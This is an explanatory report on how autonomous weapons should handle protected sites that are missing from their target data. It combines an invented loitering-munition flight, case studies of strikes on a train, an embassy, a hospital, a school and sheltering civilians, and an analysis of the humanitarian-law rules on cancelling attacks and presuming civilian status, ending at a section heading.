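# What an autonomous weapon should do when it meets a protected site missing from its target data

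## The situation and the terms needed to discuss it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human action. Before launch, people decide what kind of thing it may strike, in what area and for how long, and load those decisions into it along with maps, images and lists. Some of that information is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date, so a weapon in flight can come upon a school, a clinic, a monument or a group of civilians that its data do not show. It can then abort the strike, pause it for a human decision, or continue, depending on what its makers and users settled beforehand.

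Most autonomous weapons now in service are unlikely to encounter a protected site missing from their target data. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in. The paper also describes a trend towards using them against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place, and gives loitering munitions as an example. These are drones with built-in warheads that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

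### One flight

The flight described below is invented, but its sequence is based on a real weapon, the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how the Harpy flies into an area chosen beforehand, searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of hostile signatures and attacks whatever matches, with no further human confirmation. The weapon in this example follows the same sequence, but it uses a camera instead of a radar receiver and searches for truck-mounted rocket launchers instead of radars.

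Someone has been firing rockets from the edge of a town. An officer activates a loitering munition and sends it to search a rectangle of four kilometres by three for at most forty minutes. The munition carries the corners of the rectangle, the time limit, a stored pattern of the launcher and a map on which every building has a label. Two years ago, an analyst looking at a satellite picture labelled one long, low building by the road "warehouse". The town has since moved a primary school into it. At this point the munition has only data that came from people, and none about that building is newer than the label. The ICRC points out that the user of such a weapon, here the officer, does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

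During the search, the munition takes images that are much more recent than its map. Its software compares each shape in them with the launcher pattern and discards those that don't match. Roofs, cars and people appear in the images all the time, but they don't affect the flight unless engineers have added a second detector to look for them.

Twelve minutes in, a truck with a block of tubes on its bed pulls out from under some trees and stops beside the long building. The software compares the truck's shape and heat with the pattern, and the score passes the threshold for a match. The match is correct because the truck is a launcher. But the same frames show about twenty small, warm shapes moving in a yard thirty metres away. The munition now has conflicting records of the same place, a label reading "warehouse" and a picture of a yard full of children. It would stop because of that conflict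 only if it had a program written to compare the two, and the simplest design has no such program. In Sari's account, a weapon of this type treats a match as both validation of the target and approval to strike.

The munition turns towards the truck and begins its approach. Each time the distance halves, the figures in the image double in height, so shapes that covered a few pixels at the time of the match grow until their limbs and size are recognisable. This is awkward for the designer, because the munition gets its best evidence about the yard when it has the least time left to act on it.

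The munition reaches its last abort point while it is still above the ground. After that point, nothing can turn it away or make it harmless, so clearer images are of no use. The position of the point depends on the speed and angle of the dive, how tightly the munition can turn, and whether its fuze can still be made safe. Any request for a human decision must go out earlier. If an operator needs eight seconds to look and answer, and the radio link adds one second each way, the munition must send the request at least ten seconds before the last abort point.

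The warhead destroys the launcher and throws fragments into the yard. The explosion also destroys the munition's sensors, so unless it transmitted its pictures on the way down, the officer has a record of a successful strike on a rocket launcher and no sign that anything went wrong.

### The data and the match

Target data means everything the weapon receives before launch about what it may and may not strike. In the example, this is the rectangle, the labelled map and the launcher pattern. The launcher pattern is the target profile, the stored pattern that the weapon compares with what it senses. The British campaign group Article 36 set out the idea at length in *Target Profiles* (2019), which defines a profile as the set of conditions under which a system applies force.

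A landmine is the simplest illustration. The designer of an anti-personnel mine wants it to explode under people, but the mechanism responds to any weight of more than, say, ten kilograms on a spring. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kilograms, which fewer things exert. In both cases the profile and the intended target overlap only in part, and more sophisticated sensors don't remove the mismatch. A profile based on the heat of vehicle engines, another of Article 36's examples, matches civilian cars as well as armoured vehicles. Tightening the profile makes the weapon miss real targets whose sensor readings differ slightly from the pattern.

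The launcher profile worked perfectly, but it describes launchers and contains nothing about what may stand next to one. A better launcher profile would therefore not have protected the children in the yard.

The no-strike list, a military list of objects that may not be attacked, is supposed to fill that gap. Sari describes how NATO, the Western military alliance, draws up its lists. Staff locate and describe an object, check how accurate and recent the intelligence on it is, and review whether it is a lawful target. They then put it on a list of targets, a list of restricted targets or the no-strike list. If everyone in the headquarters believes a school is a warehouse, nobody has a reason to put it on the no-strike list, so loading the full list into the munition would not have helped in this flight.

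NATO's procedure has one more check before the strike. Positive identification establishes, by eye or by sensor, that the thing about to be hit is the approved target. In a crewed aircraft, a person looks at the scene during this step and may notice the yard while looking for the truck. An autonomous weapon substitutes the match, which establishes only identity. Sari expects such weapons to take over mainly this last part of the targeting process (finding, fixing and engaging individual members of a category that people chose earlier) because a munition cannot carry the computing power and intelligence feeds of a headquarters. The weapon would therefore handle the stage at which a wrong label is most likely to conflict with the actual scene, and it would have the least background information for resolving that conflict.

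### What is and is not an autonomous weapon

A missile that flies to fixed coordinates falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Article 36 bases the distinction on what the human commander specifies. For a shell, or a bomb aimed at a set of coordinates, the commander specifies a "where and when", whereas for an autonomous weapon the commander specifies a "what" and the sensors determine the place and time. Wrong data can send a coordinate-guided missile into a school just as easily, but the missile has no sensor observing the target, so it cannot react to what is there.

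The distinction is harder to draw for missiles that home in on their target. Sari's example is a missile fired at one particular radar, which follows that radar's signal to improve its aim but does not choose among radars. If the same missile is allowed to attack any radar of a certain class within a search area, it selects its own target. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, the chair of the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons explains the distinction in much the same way. Personnel who pick out a particular formation have determined the target, but if they name a class and the system works out which objects in it to engage, the weapon is autonomous. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), specified that a human setting the target's parameters does not by itself take a system out of the category. The officer in the example named a class and a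 rectangle, so the munition is autonomous on this reading.

Software that only recommends targets differs from an autonomous weapon because it applies no force, and at least one human decision stands between its output and an explosion. It may sift satellite images and telephone data and propose a building for attack. UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, an explanatory page by the UN's disarmament office, gives the simpler example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them itself. Both technologies can still be used in the same strike. If such software had suggested the label "warehouse" and a hurried analyst had accepted it, the error would have become part of the munition's target data.

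No binding international definition exists. The expert group's chair told the meeting that prepared the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* on Certain Conventional Weapons that the group had adopted its characterization by consensus. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the conference ended in November 2026 without opening treaty negotiations, though states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument of unsettled legal status. The wording at the top of this section follows the US Defense Department and the ICRC. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) consider that wording too broad for most purposes. They also note that a weapon that "can" select targets might stop counting as autonomous whenever it breaks down, so they add the words "if properly functioning".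 The addition is worth keeping because a munition with a failing camera is the kind that may overlook a schoolyard. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, but Sari does not, because a mine only reacts and chooses nothing. This dispute matters little here, since an ordinary mine has no way to call off an attack.

### Abort, pause and continue

To abort is to cancel the strike permanently. The designer must also decide whether the munition then flies home, searches for another launcher or destroys itself over an empty field, because it is still armed and has to come down somewhere.

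To pause is to delay the strike to gather more information or let a human decide. Loitering munitions can do this more easily than most weapons because they are built to circle. But the pause ends when fuel runs low, the launcher drives off, the radio link drops, or a diving munition reaches the last point at which it can abort. Any weapon that can pause therefore needs a default response, which is what it does when it is in doubt and no human answers. The default can only be to abort or to continue, and where communications are poor, it will determine the outcome in many cases that the pause was meant to refer to a human.

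Continuing means carrying out the strike as planned. A weapon that cannot detect the school also continues, even though nobody has made a decision about the school. An observer on the ground could not tell this from a deliberate choice to continue, and anyone who investigates the strike will want to know which it was.

In this report, a miss occurs when the software fails to notice a protected entity, for example by mistaking children for warm patches of concrete. A false alarm occurs when it mistakes a lawful target for a protected entity, such as a rocket crew for a group of pupils. Engineers who work on finding launchers use the terms the other way round, so for them a miss occurs when the software fails to detect a launcher.

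### Protected entities and the three rules

A protected entity is a person or object that the law forbids attacking, such as a civilian, a school, a hospital or a monument. Some also have special protection, which means extra rules beyond those for civilian objects in general. The main examples are medical units, cultural property and dams. Most of the rules on attacks in wars between states are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty to which the United States is not a party.

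Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. It applies when the target is lawful, as the launcher is.

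Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out precautions in attack, which are the duties to verify targets, limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if the facts turn out to differ from what the attacker believed.

### Four encounters

A weapon can meet a protected site missing from its data in several different situations, and a response that suits one may be wrong for another.

In the worst cases, the weapon aims at the protected entity itself. In the ICRC's example, a weapon set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over finds similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A wrong coordinate or a mislabeled building can have the same result. There is no military gain to weigh against the harm, because what the weapon attacks was never a military target.

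In the opening flight, the protected entity lies within the blast. The launcher is real and may fire again within minutes, so continuing serves a military purpose, while aborting would lead to harm, possibly including deaths on the other side of the front. The weapon also has options it would not have if the aim point were wrong. It might wait until the truck drives on, or dive from another direction so that the fragments fly away from the yard.

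Sometimes the protected entity arrives after launch. Suppose the building was an empty warehouse when the officer activated the munition, and families ran into it ten minutes later to escape the shelling. The target data were correct at launch, so no check beforehand would have found the problem. Only the munition's sensors, or a message from someone watching, can reveal that the families are there. The ICRC notes that such changes become more likely as the search area grows and the flight gets longer. Forty minutes is a long flight over the edge of a town.

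The entity's status may also be in doubt. The figures in the yard may be pupils or soldiers unloading rockets, and the building may be a school that troops took over last week. Better images settle some of these cases. Others remain uncertain even with a perfect image, because the answer depends on how people are using the building, which a camera may be unable to show.

These descriptions overlap because they concern different things. The aim point and blast cases are about where the protected entity is, the moving-in case is about when it got there, and the doubt case is about how sure anyone can be of its status. Children who arrive for the afternoon session while the munition is circling are within the blast and have moved in since launch, and from two kilometres up their status may well be in doubt too. A specification has to cover such combinations using only what the munition can measure.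 Its camera can show that there are people in the yard, but not whether they were there an hour ago.

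## How protected sites get missed: five strikes

In the invented flight, a single outdated label hid a school. Real strikes on protected sites have usually resulted from several mistakes, and official inquiries have traced some of them step by step. The five strikes described here hit a passenger train, an embassy, a hospital, a school and a group of sheltering civilians.

In the first four cases, people picked each target and aimed the bombs, shells and missiles, so the weapons were not autonomous in the sense used here. Only the drone in the fifth case may have been. The first four still matter because an autonomous weapon would get its target data from the same sorts of maps, databases and analysts. But they are a poor guide to how common each mistake is, because they all drew enough attention for someone to investigate.

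### The train on the Grdelica bridge, April 1999

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia while a five-carriage passenger train was crossing it. Two bombs hit the train, killing at least ten people and injuring at least fifteen. A committee at the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY, later examined the attack to decide whether it called for a criminal investigation.

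A crew member guided the bombs from many miles away by keeping a cross on the aim point on a screen about five inches wide. The target data were correct. NATO said the bridge was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo, and the committee accepted that it was a lawful target. The data did not include the train, which appears in the cockpit video only after the crew has released the first bomb.

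Accounts differ on how long the crew had to react. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said they had less than a second. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on the video NATO released, questioned the footage's speed and argued that the crew had considerably longer. The committee answered that even Wenz's estimate probably left less than seven or eight seconds for someone in a fast aircraft with several other jobs to do.

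Seven seconds is enough time for software that examines many frames a second to detect a train, though it is very little for a person. But Clark also said that the controller could not dump the bomb by the time he saw the train. If the last chance to abort came before the train entered the picture, faster detection would not have saved anyone. The committee's findings do not show which came first.

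The second bomb is harder to excuse. By Clark's account, the crew member realised that he had hit a train, but circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge because it was still standing. Smoke and cloud then blocked the view, the train had slid forward, and the second bomb hit parts of it too. The committee split over whether this was reckless, but agreed not to recommend an investigation. The crew already knew they had hit a train, so they didn't need a better sensor and could have waited until they could see where the train was.

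### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999

Less than four weeks later, shortly before midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The attack killed three people and injured about fifteen of the fifty or so in the buildings. The weapons, which Intel Today's *On This Day — USAF Bombs Chinese Embassy in Belgrade* (2022) identifies as five Joint Direct Attack Munitions, used satellite navigation to steer themselves to their coordinates and worked perfectly.

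The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, which the CIA had proposed. In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, Tenet (1999), the CIA's director, told Congress in detail how the coordinates came to be wrong. An intelligence officer had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, and needed its coordinates. None of the three maps he used showed the headquarters, and none had the embassy in the right place. So he estimated the position with land navigation methods that soldiers learn for locating distant objects, which are only approximate. The position he arrived at was the embassy's, about 300 metres from the headquarters.

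Staff then checked whether anything off-limits stood nearby. This should have caught the error, but every database that listed the embassy still had it at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building several times. A 1997 intelligence report contained the correct address, but nobody had copied it into the databases. Tenet said embassies received little attention because the databases existed to catalogue targets.

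In a further review, the coordinates on the target sheet matched a database entry, but the check was circular because another analyst had made that entry for the same target. In three meetings at the CIA, nobody asked how the officer had found the location.

A CIA officer with no role in the targeting nearly stopped the strike. He remembered that the procurement agency was a block away from the marked building, and on 4 May he telephoned the task force in Naples. He found supporting information that evening but left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he came back on 7 May, he learned that the strike was that night. He called Naples again when the bomber was already on its way, but he did not suspect that the building was an embassy, and the people there understood him to mean that it was another, equally lawful part of the agency.

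Satellite pictures had shown no flags, seals or clear markings on the building, and nothing in flight gave the crew reason to doubt their coordinates. The planners had tried to protect the neighbours they knew of. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, testified alongside Tenet that they timed the attack for around midnight partly to spare anyone using a nearby sports facility.

Hamre proposed that every target folder for a city should state how the analyst located the building and how confident he was. An autonomous weapon needs this information at least as much as a headquarters does, because surveyed coordinates look the same as rough estimates unless someone loads the margin of error with them.

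### The hospital in Kunduz, October 2015

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), the medical charity, sent the coordinates of its trauma centre in Kunduz, Afghanistan, to American and NATO commands on 29 September 2015, after the Taliban had taken most of the city. US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that staff had entered the location correctly on the no-strike list. On 3 October, an American AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that circles a target and fires cannon from its side, shelled the hospital for about half an hour.

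Campbell (2015), the general commanding US forces in Afghanistan, described the sequence in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*. The crew took off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency call, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data. On the way, the aircraft's electronics failed, so the crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages. They then believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the city.

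Their actual target was a former headquarters of the Afghan intelligence service, which Afghan forces believed insurgents had occupied. The ground team sent the right coordinates, but the aircraft's sensors were less accurate at eight miles and directed the crew to an open field more than 300 metres from the building. The crew looked for the nearest large structure that fitted the verbal description and found the hospital.

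The crew then had 68 minutes to observe the compound, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*. When they returned to their normal orbit, the same coordinates lined up with the correct building, but by then they were relying on the description. They saw nine unarmed people walking about and no hostile activity. Sisk (2016), in *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'*, reports that they repeatedly asked the ground controller to confirm the target. The controller told them that the Taliban held the compound and that the people were hostile. When they asked whether he meant the T-shaped building, he cleared them to fire.

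The controller could not see the hospital. He was answering questions about the building he had in mind, but the crew thought he meant the one on their screen. This is a difficult case for anyone who wants a weapon to pause and ask a human. The crew noticed that something was off, held fire and asked, but the reply made things worse because the controller had less information than they did.

A minute before firing, the crew radioed the building's coordinates, which were the hospital's, to their headquarters at Bagram. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there checked the coordinates against it. According to Campbell's statement, the command had no single system for checking proposed targets against the list.

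Firing began at 2.08 a.m., MSF staff started calling American officials at about 2.19, and the shelling went on until about 2.37. The investigation found at least 30 dead and 37 injured. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counts 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

A camera might not have helped much. CENTCOM found that the hospital had no internationally recognised medical emblem that the crew could readily see at night. But comparing two sets of coordinates would have worked in the dark, and the armed forces adopted something close to it. According to CENTCOM (2016), aircraft systems now carry the no-strike database from take-off, which reduces reliance on messages sent after launch.

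### The school in Minab, February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

At least one of the weapons was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a stored aim point. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports signs of at least seven explosions along about 325 metres of the site. The conflict monitoring group Airwars (2026) attributes the damage at the school and a neighbouring pharmacy to at least two missiles, while some Iranian officials say there were three.

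The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door. AP (2026) found that the Iranians had fenced it off and converted it more than ten years before the strike. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the US armed forces develop targets, still listed it as military when it passed the target to Central Command, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

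An American analyst recorded the building's new use in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 had already shown brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Bloomberg reported on the inquiry's findings in September 2026, and the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV summarised the American reporting in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). An official had given AP a similar account in July, adding that the people who developed the target did not know it was a school. They could have found out from a web search, since the school had its own website.

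Investigators also criticised the use of Maven, a battlefield intelligence system made by the American company Palantir. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Whatever the contract says, staff should not have relied on Maven for a check that Palantir does not accept responsibility for.

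Three CNN sources give a somewhat different account in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They say the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again, and that commanders ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts can be true if they concern different software or different kinds of alert. The difference matters for design, because a missing warning has to be built, while one that users ignore needs a rule about who may dismiss it and on what grounds.

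Staff cuts are another suspected cause. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the administration, includes them among the causes in Bloomberg's report. AP has firmer evidence. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that cuts there had halted work on updating no-strike lists, which people at the Pentagon already knew were out of date.

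Unlike in Belgrade and Kunduz, a camera could have picked up plenty. The strike came in daylight under a clear sky, while the school was sending pupils home because the war had started. A teacher who survived said, in testimony that Airwars collected, that she was standing in the yard with her preschool class when the first missile hit at around 11.16, and that the second hit less than a minute later. But a Tomahawk flying to a stored aim point has no software to detect children, so stopping this one would have required a person who knew about the school and could reach whoever controlled the missile.

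Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official Iranian figure from 168 to 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus. Airwars, which last updated its record on 8 October, lists at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under, and AP gives the group's full range as 157 to 168. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, cite Iranian officials for a toll of more than 175. The New Arab, citing Iranian state media, reports 168 children and 14 teachers killed, which would make 182. Airwars' 157 is the most reliable minimum because it is based on individual names.

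The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised the report "when the appropriate time is right", and in July a Pentagon official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was continuing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites CNN's sources as saying that Central Command had already had the independent investigator's findings since April. Officials involved in the inquiry said that some people in the Pentagon had known within hours that the United States was responsible. CCTV noted in September that Washington still had not publicly admitted responsibility.

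### The drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) relays The New York Times' reporting on the strike. The drone resembled a small model aeroplane, and its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Forensic analysis showed it was flying without a link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

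Without a link, nobody could have called the drone off after launch, but that doesn't show that it chose its own target. If the operators loaded the position of a particular petrol station and the chip only handled navigation and the final approach, the drone was closer to a guided missile. If they loaded the appearance of propane tanks and let the drone search for some, it was an autonomous weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", which suggests the second, but the other facts he gives fit both.

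*Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a November report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, is more cautious. In its foreword, Jan Egeland mentions reports of at least one case, possibly this one, in which a drone with AI on board "apparently" selected a target without human oversight.

Much else is unknown, including whether the people were ever in the camera's view, whether the software could recognise a person, and whether it had any instruction to abort. It is also unclear whether the tanks were a lawful target. The collision may have had nothing to do with targeting. If a drone clips a building because it misjudged its height, even a flawless detector for civilians would not have prevented the collision.

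### Sorting the failures

Four kinds of failure explain most cases in which protected sites are overlooked. Stale data were once true, but nobody corrected them. Data not carried aboard were correct but stayed on the ground. A wrong aim point means that the weapon or its crew aimed at something other than the intended target. Late arrival means that the protected entity turned up after the decision to strike. A single strike can involve more than one of these failures.

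| Strike | Failure | Could an on-board check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grdelica, first bomb | Late arrival | Only if the bomb could still turn away when the train appeared |
| Grdelica, second bomb | Late arrival, already known to the crew | Yes, with a rule to wait for a clear view |
| Belgrade | Wrong aim point, stale data | Almost certainly not |
| Kunduz | Data not carried aboard, wrong aim point | Yes, by comparing coordinates with the no-strike list |
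| Minab | Stale data | Possibly, with a camera and software to recognise a school or children |
| Zaporizhzhia | Unknown; the drone failed to clear a building | Unknown |

The simplest check is to load the no-strike list onto the weapon and compare the aim point with it just before firing, but this works only if the list is correct. It would have stopped the attack in Kunduz, since the crew had the hospital's exact coordinates a minute beforehand. It would not have helped in Belgrade, where the list placed the embassy four miles from its real location. It also would not have saved the school in Minab if, as the AP's sources suggest, the people keeping the lists were using the same outdated information as everyone else.

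At Minab, the check would have needed fresh evidence from a sensor pointed at the site, software able to recognise what was there, and authority to abort a strike on a building that a headquarters had approved by name. That is much more demanding than comparing coordinates, and the engineering is less certain. Even this check would probably have failed in Belgrade, because the embassy looked like an office building from above and so, presumably, did the intended target. The best remaining chance there was the man on the telephone, but the air force needed a quick way to turn doubts on the ground into a recall order.

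Any such check would also run on the many strikes where nothing is wrong. Hamre told Congress that about 30 of some 9,300 strikes in the Kosovo campaign had killed people by mistake. If an on-board check had wrongly stopped one in a hundred of the others, it would have aborted about 93 sound strikes to prevent at most 30 bad ones. An aborted strike on a bridge or an office block may matter little, because the aircraft can come back the next night, but a rocket launcher will probably have moved by then.

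## What the law requires when new facts appear during an attack

The law sometimes requires an attacker to stop even if the target will escape. Under the central rule, Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once it "becomes apparent" that the objective is civilian, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

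### Article 57(2)(b), element by element

The objective is the thing under attack. If it turns out to be civilian, or to have special protection that still holds, the attack must stop, however much it would have achieved. But to decide whether harm would be excessive, someone has to compare it with the military advantage. In the opening flight, the objective is the launcher, which is military, so the school thirty metres away matters only in that comparison.

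New facts about the target can require an attack to stop, even if they don't concern civilians. The ICRC points out that an object stops being a military objective once destroying it no longer offers a definite military advantage, and that a civilian vehicle requisitioned by soldiers is a military objective only while they are using it. If friendly troops capture the launcher while the munition is still circling, the strike has to stop even if nothing else in the yard has changed.

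The Protocol does not define "becomes apparent", but the words suggest something more than a suspicion and less than proof. They leave open who has to be aware of the fact. Article 41, on enemies who are out of the fight, is stricter because it protects anyone who "should be recognized" as such, so an attacker who overlooks what was in plain view has no excuse. Article 57(2)(b) has no such phrase and, read alone, would favour an attacker who looked away. Other duties prevent this in most cases. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians, and the ICRC takes the duty of precaution to include collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. An officer who switches off a working video link therefore can't use the defence that nothing became apparent.

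The phrase is harder to apply when a munition's software has detected the children but the munition has no communication link. On the narrowest reading, the duty never arises, because no person knows they are there. But then an attacker could escape the rule by buying weapons that report nothing. It seems sounder to place responsibility on the people who could have connected the detector to an abort command before launch.

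The Protocol doesn't define "cancelled" or "suspended" either, but they correspond closely to abort and pause. The right choice depends on whether the obstacle can go away. If the aim point is a school, the weapon should abort, because the building will still be a school in half an hour. If the obstacle is children in a school yard, a pause may be enough, because they may leave when the bell rings. A suspended attack can resume only once the facts that stopped it have changed. So if one of the grounds for stopping is already apparent, the weapon has to abort when a pause ends because fuel runs low or the link drops. Continuing by default can be lawful only if the pause began on a suspicion that fell short of the legal threshold.

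Article 57(2)(a) applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but 57(2)(b) doesn't specify whom it binds, so it covers pilots, gunners and controllers as well as planners. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty in 57(2)(b) binds only people who have the authority and the practical possibility to stop the attack. On that reading, the officer in the example has the duty only while the radio link works, and nobody else takes it over when the link drops.

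Lawyers also disagree about when an autonomous weapon's attack begins, which matters because the duty to cancel applies to an attack. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. Article 57(2)(b) then covers all forty minutes of the search. If the attack began only when the software matched the truck, the rule would cover just the last few seconds, and the planners' duties would have to cover the rest. The ICRC's reading is more useful in practice because it obliges the officer to react if someone phones after twelve minutes to report families in the warehouse.

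### The duty to verify

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military and has no special protection. Before an attack, the attacker needs positive grounds for believing that the target is lawful, so ignorance is a reason not to strike. Once someone has verified the target, the burden shifts, and the attack may go ahead unless new facts show that it must stop.

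An autonomous weapon disrupts this sequence because there is no particular target to verify at launch. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and identifying the individual object. The officer in the example could decide beforehand that launchers of a certain type are military objectives, but he could not verify this truck, which was still under the trees. Sari concludes that the duty to verify applies to the actual object and continues after activation until someone or something has identified it.

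The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal assessments, and must do so before activation because no human intervenes later. The user must therefore be satisfied that a strike anywhere in the search area, at any time during the flight, would be lawful. An officer who cannot rule out an unlisted school beside the road should make the search area smaller, shorten the flight or use something else. Sari's account would allow activation in more cases, but part of the verification must then happen during the flight. He also notes that verification must come before any proportionality assessment, so an officer who is still verifying cannot have finished weighing the harm.

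The two views differ on whether a machine may make the legal judgement, but the officer has a problem under both, because a two-year-old label is poor evidence about a building at the edge of an inhabited town and the simple munition in the example does no further checks.

### States outside the treaty

Customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding, applies even to countries that never joined the Protocol. Rule 19 of the ICRC's study of customary law requires each party to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be disproportionate. Feasible means practicable given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

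The treaty uses an unqualified "shall", while the customary rule, Rule 19, requires "everything feasible". The difference is probably small, since nobody can be obliged to stop a weapon that can no longer be stopped. Rule 19 also does not mention special protection, but other customary rules protect hospitals and cultural property.

The United States is the most important state outside the Protocol. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* (2019) warns American troops that their partners are often bound by treaties the United States has not joined. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, a 2011 survey of American policies and legal statements, found no single authoritative list of the Protocol's rules that the United States accepts as customary law, so identifying them is laborious. But the Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires feasible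 precautions in conducting attacks as well as in planning them, so American forces cannot disregard what they learn after launch.

### Doubt

Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

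These presumptions help decide what to do when a fact is suspected but not yet apparent. Suppose the stored data list a former school as a barracks, and the camera shows figures that might be soldiers or pupils. Nobody has to prove that they are pupils. While the doubt lasts, the law treats the school as a civilian object, so the attack must stop.

Article 52(3) settles doubt about how the enemy is using a school, but not doubt about whether a concrete building is a school or a bunker. To resolve that second doubt, the attacker has to rely on the duty to verify. Nobody is aiming at the figures beside the launcher, but Article 50(1) requires the attacker to count them as civilians when estimating harm, unless there is good reason to think otherwise.

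The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is enough, and almost every strike involves some. Several states explained their own reading when they ratified:

- Britain applies the presumption about persons only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of all the information reasonably available. It also declared that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve his military situation.
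- France made a similar exception for the safety of troops and the military situation, without the word "substantial".
- Spain declared that a commander's decision need not rest on more than the relevant information that was available and obtainable at the time.
- Norway attached no such reading, so the treaty's unqualified "doubt" applies.

The exception for troops applies less strongly to an uncrewed munition, because aborting the attack puts no pilot at risk. But the targeted launcher may still fire at soldiers elsewhere.

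The United States changed its position on presuming civilian status in 2023. The Department of Defense's 2015 manual denied that customary law contains any such presumption, according to a post in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the West Point military academy. According to another post in the series, the reason given in the old manual was that a presumption could encourage defenders to mix military objectives with civilians. Under the revised text, commanders must presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. When the department announced the change, it added that commanders may still act quickly on good-faith assessments.

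Military lawyers disagreed about the revision. One Lieber Institute contributor welcomed it, saying it corrected a misstatement of international law. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argued that the revision was a mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters.

The American presumption still looks weaker than the Protocol's. If a camera picks up signs of both soldiers and pupils, there is doubt, and under the Protocol the school is still presumed civilian. An American commander might decide in good faith that the same information "indicates" soldiers. However, as a Lieber Institute commentary on the new wording notes, the decision must also be consistent with the duty to take feasible precautions to verify, so he could not stop at the first sign of soldiers. None of these states has expressed doubt as a percentage, so an engineer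 who sets a threshold in software is making a policy choice that the law leaves open.

### Special protection and people out of the fight

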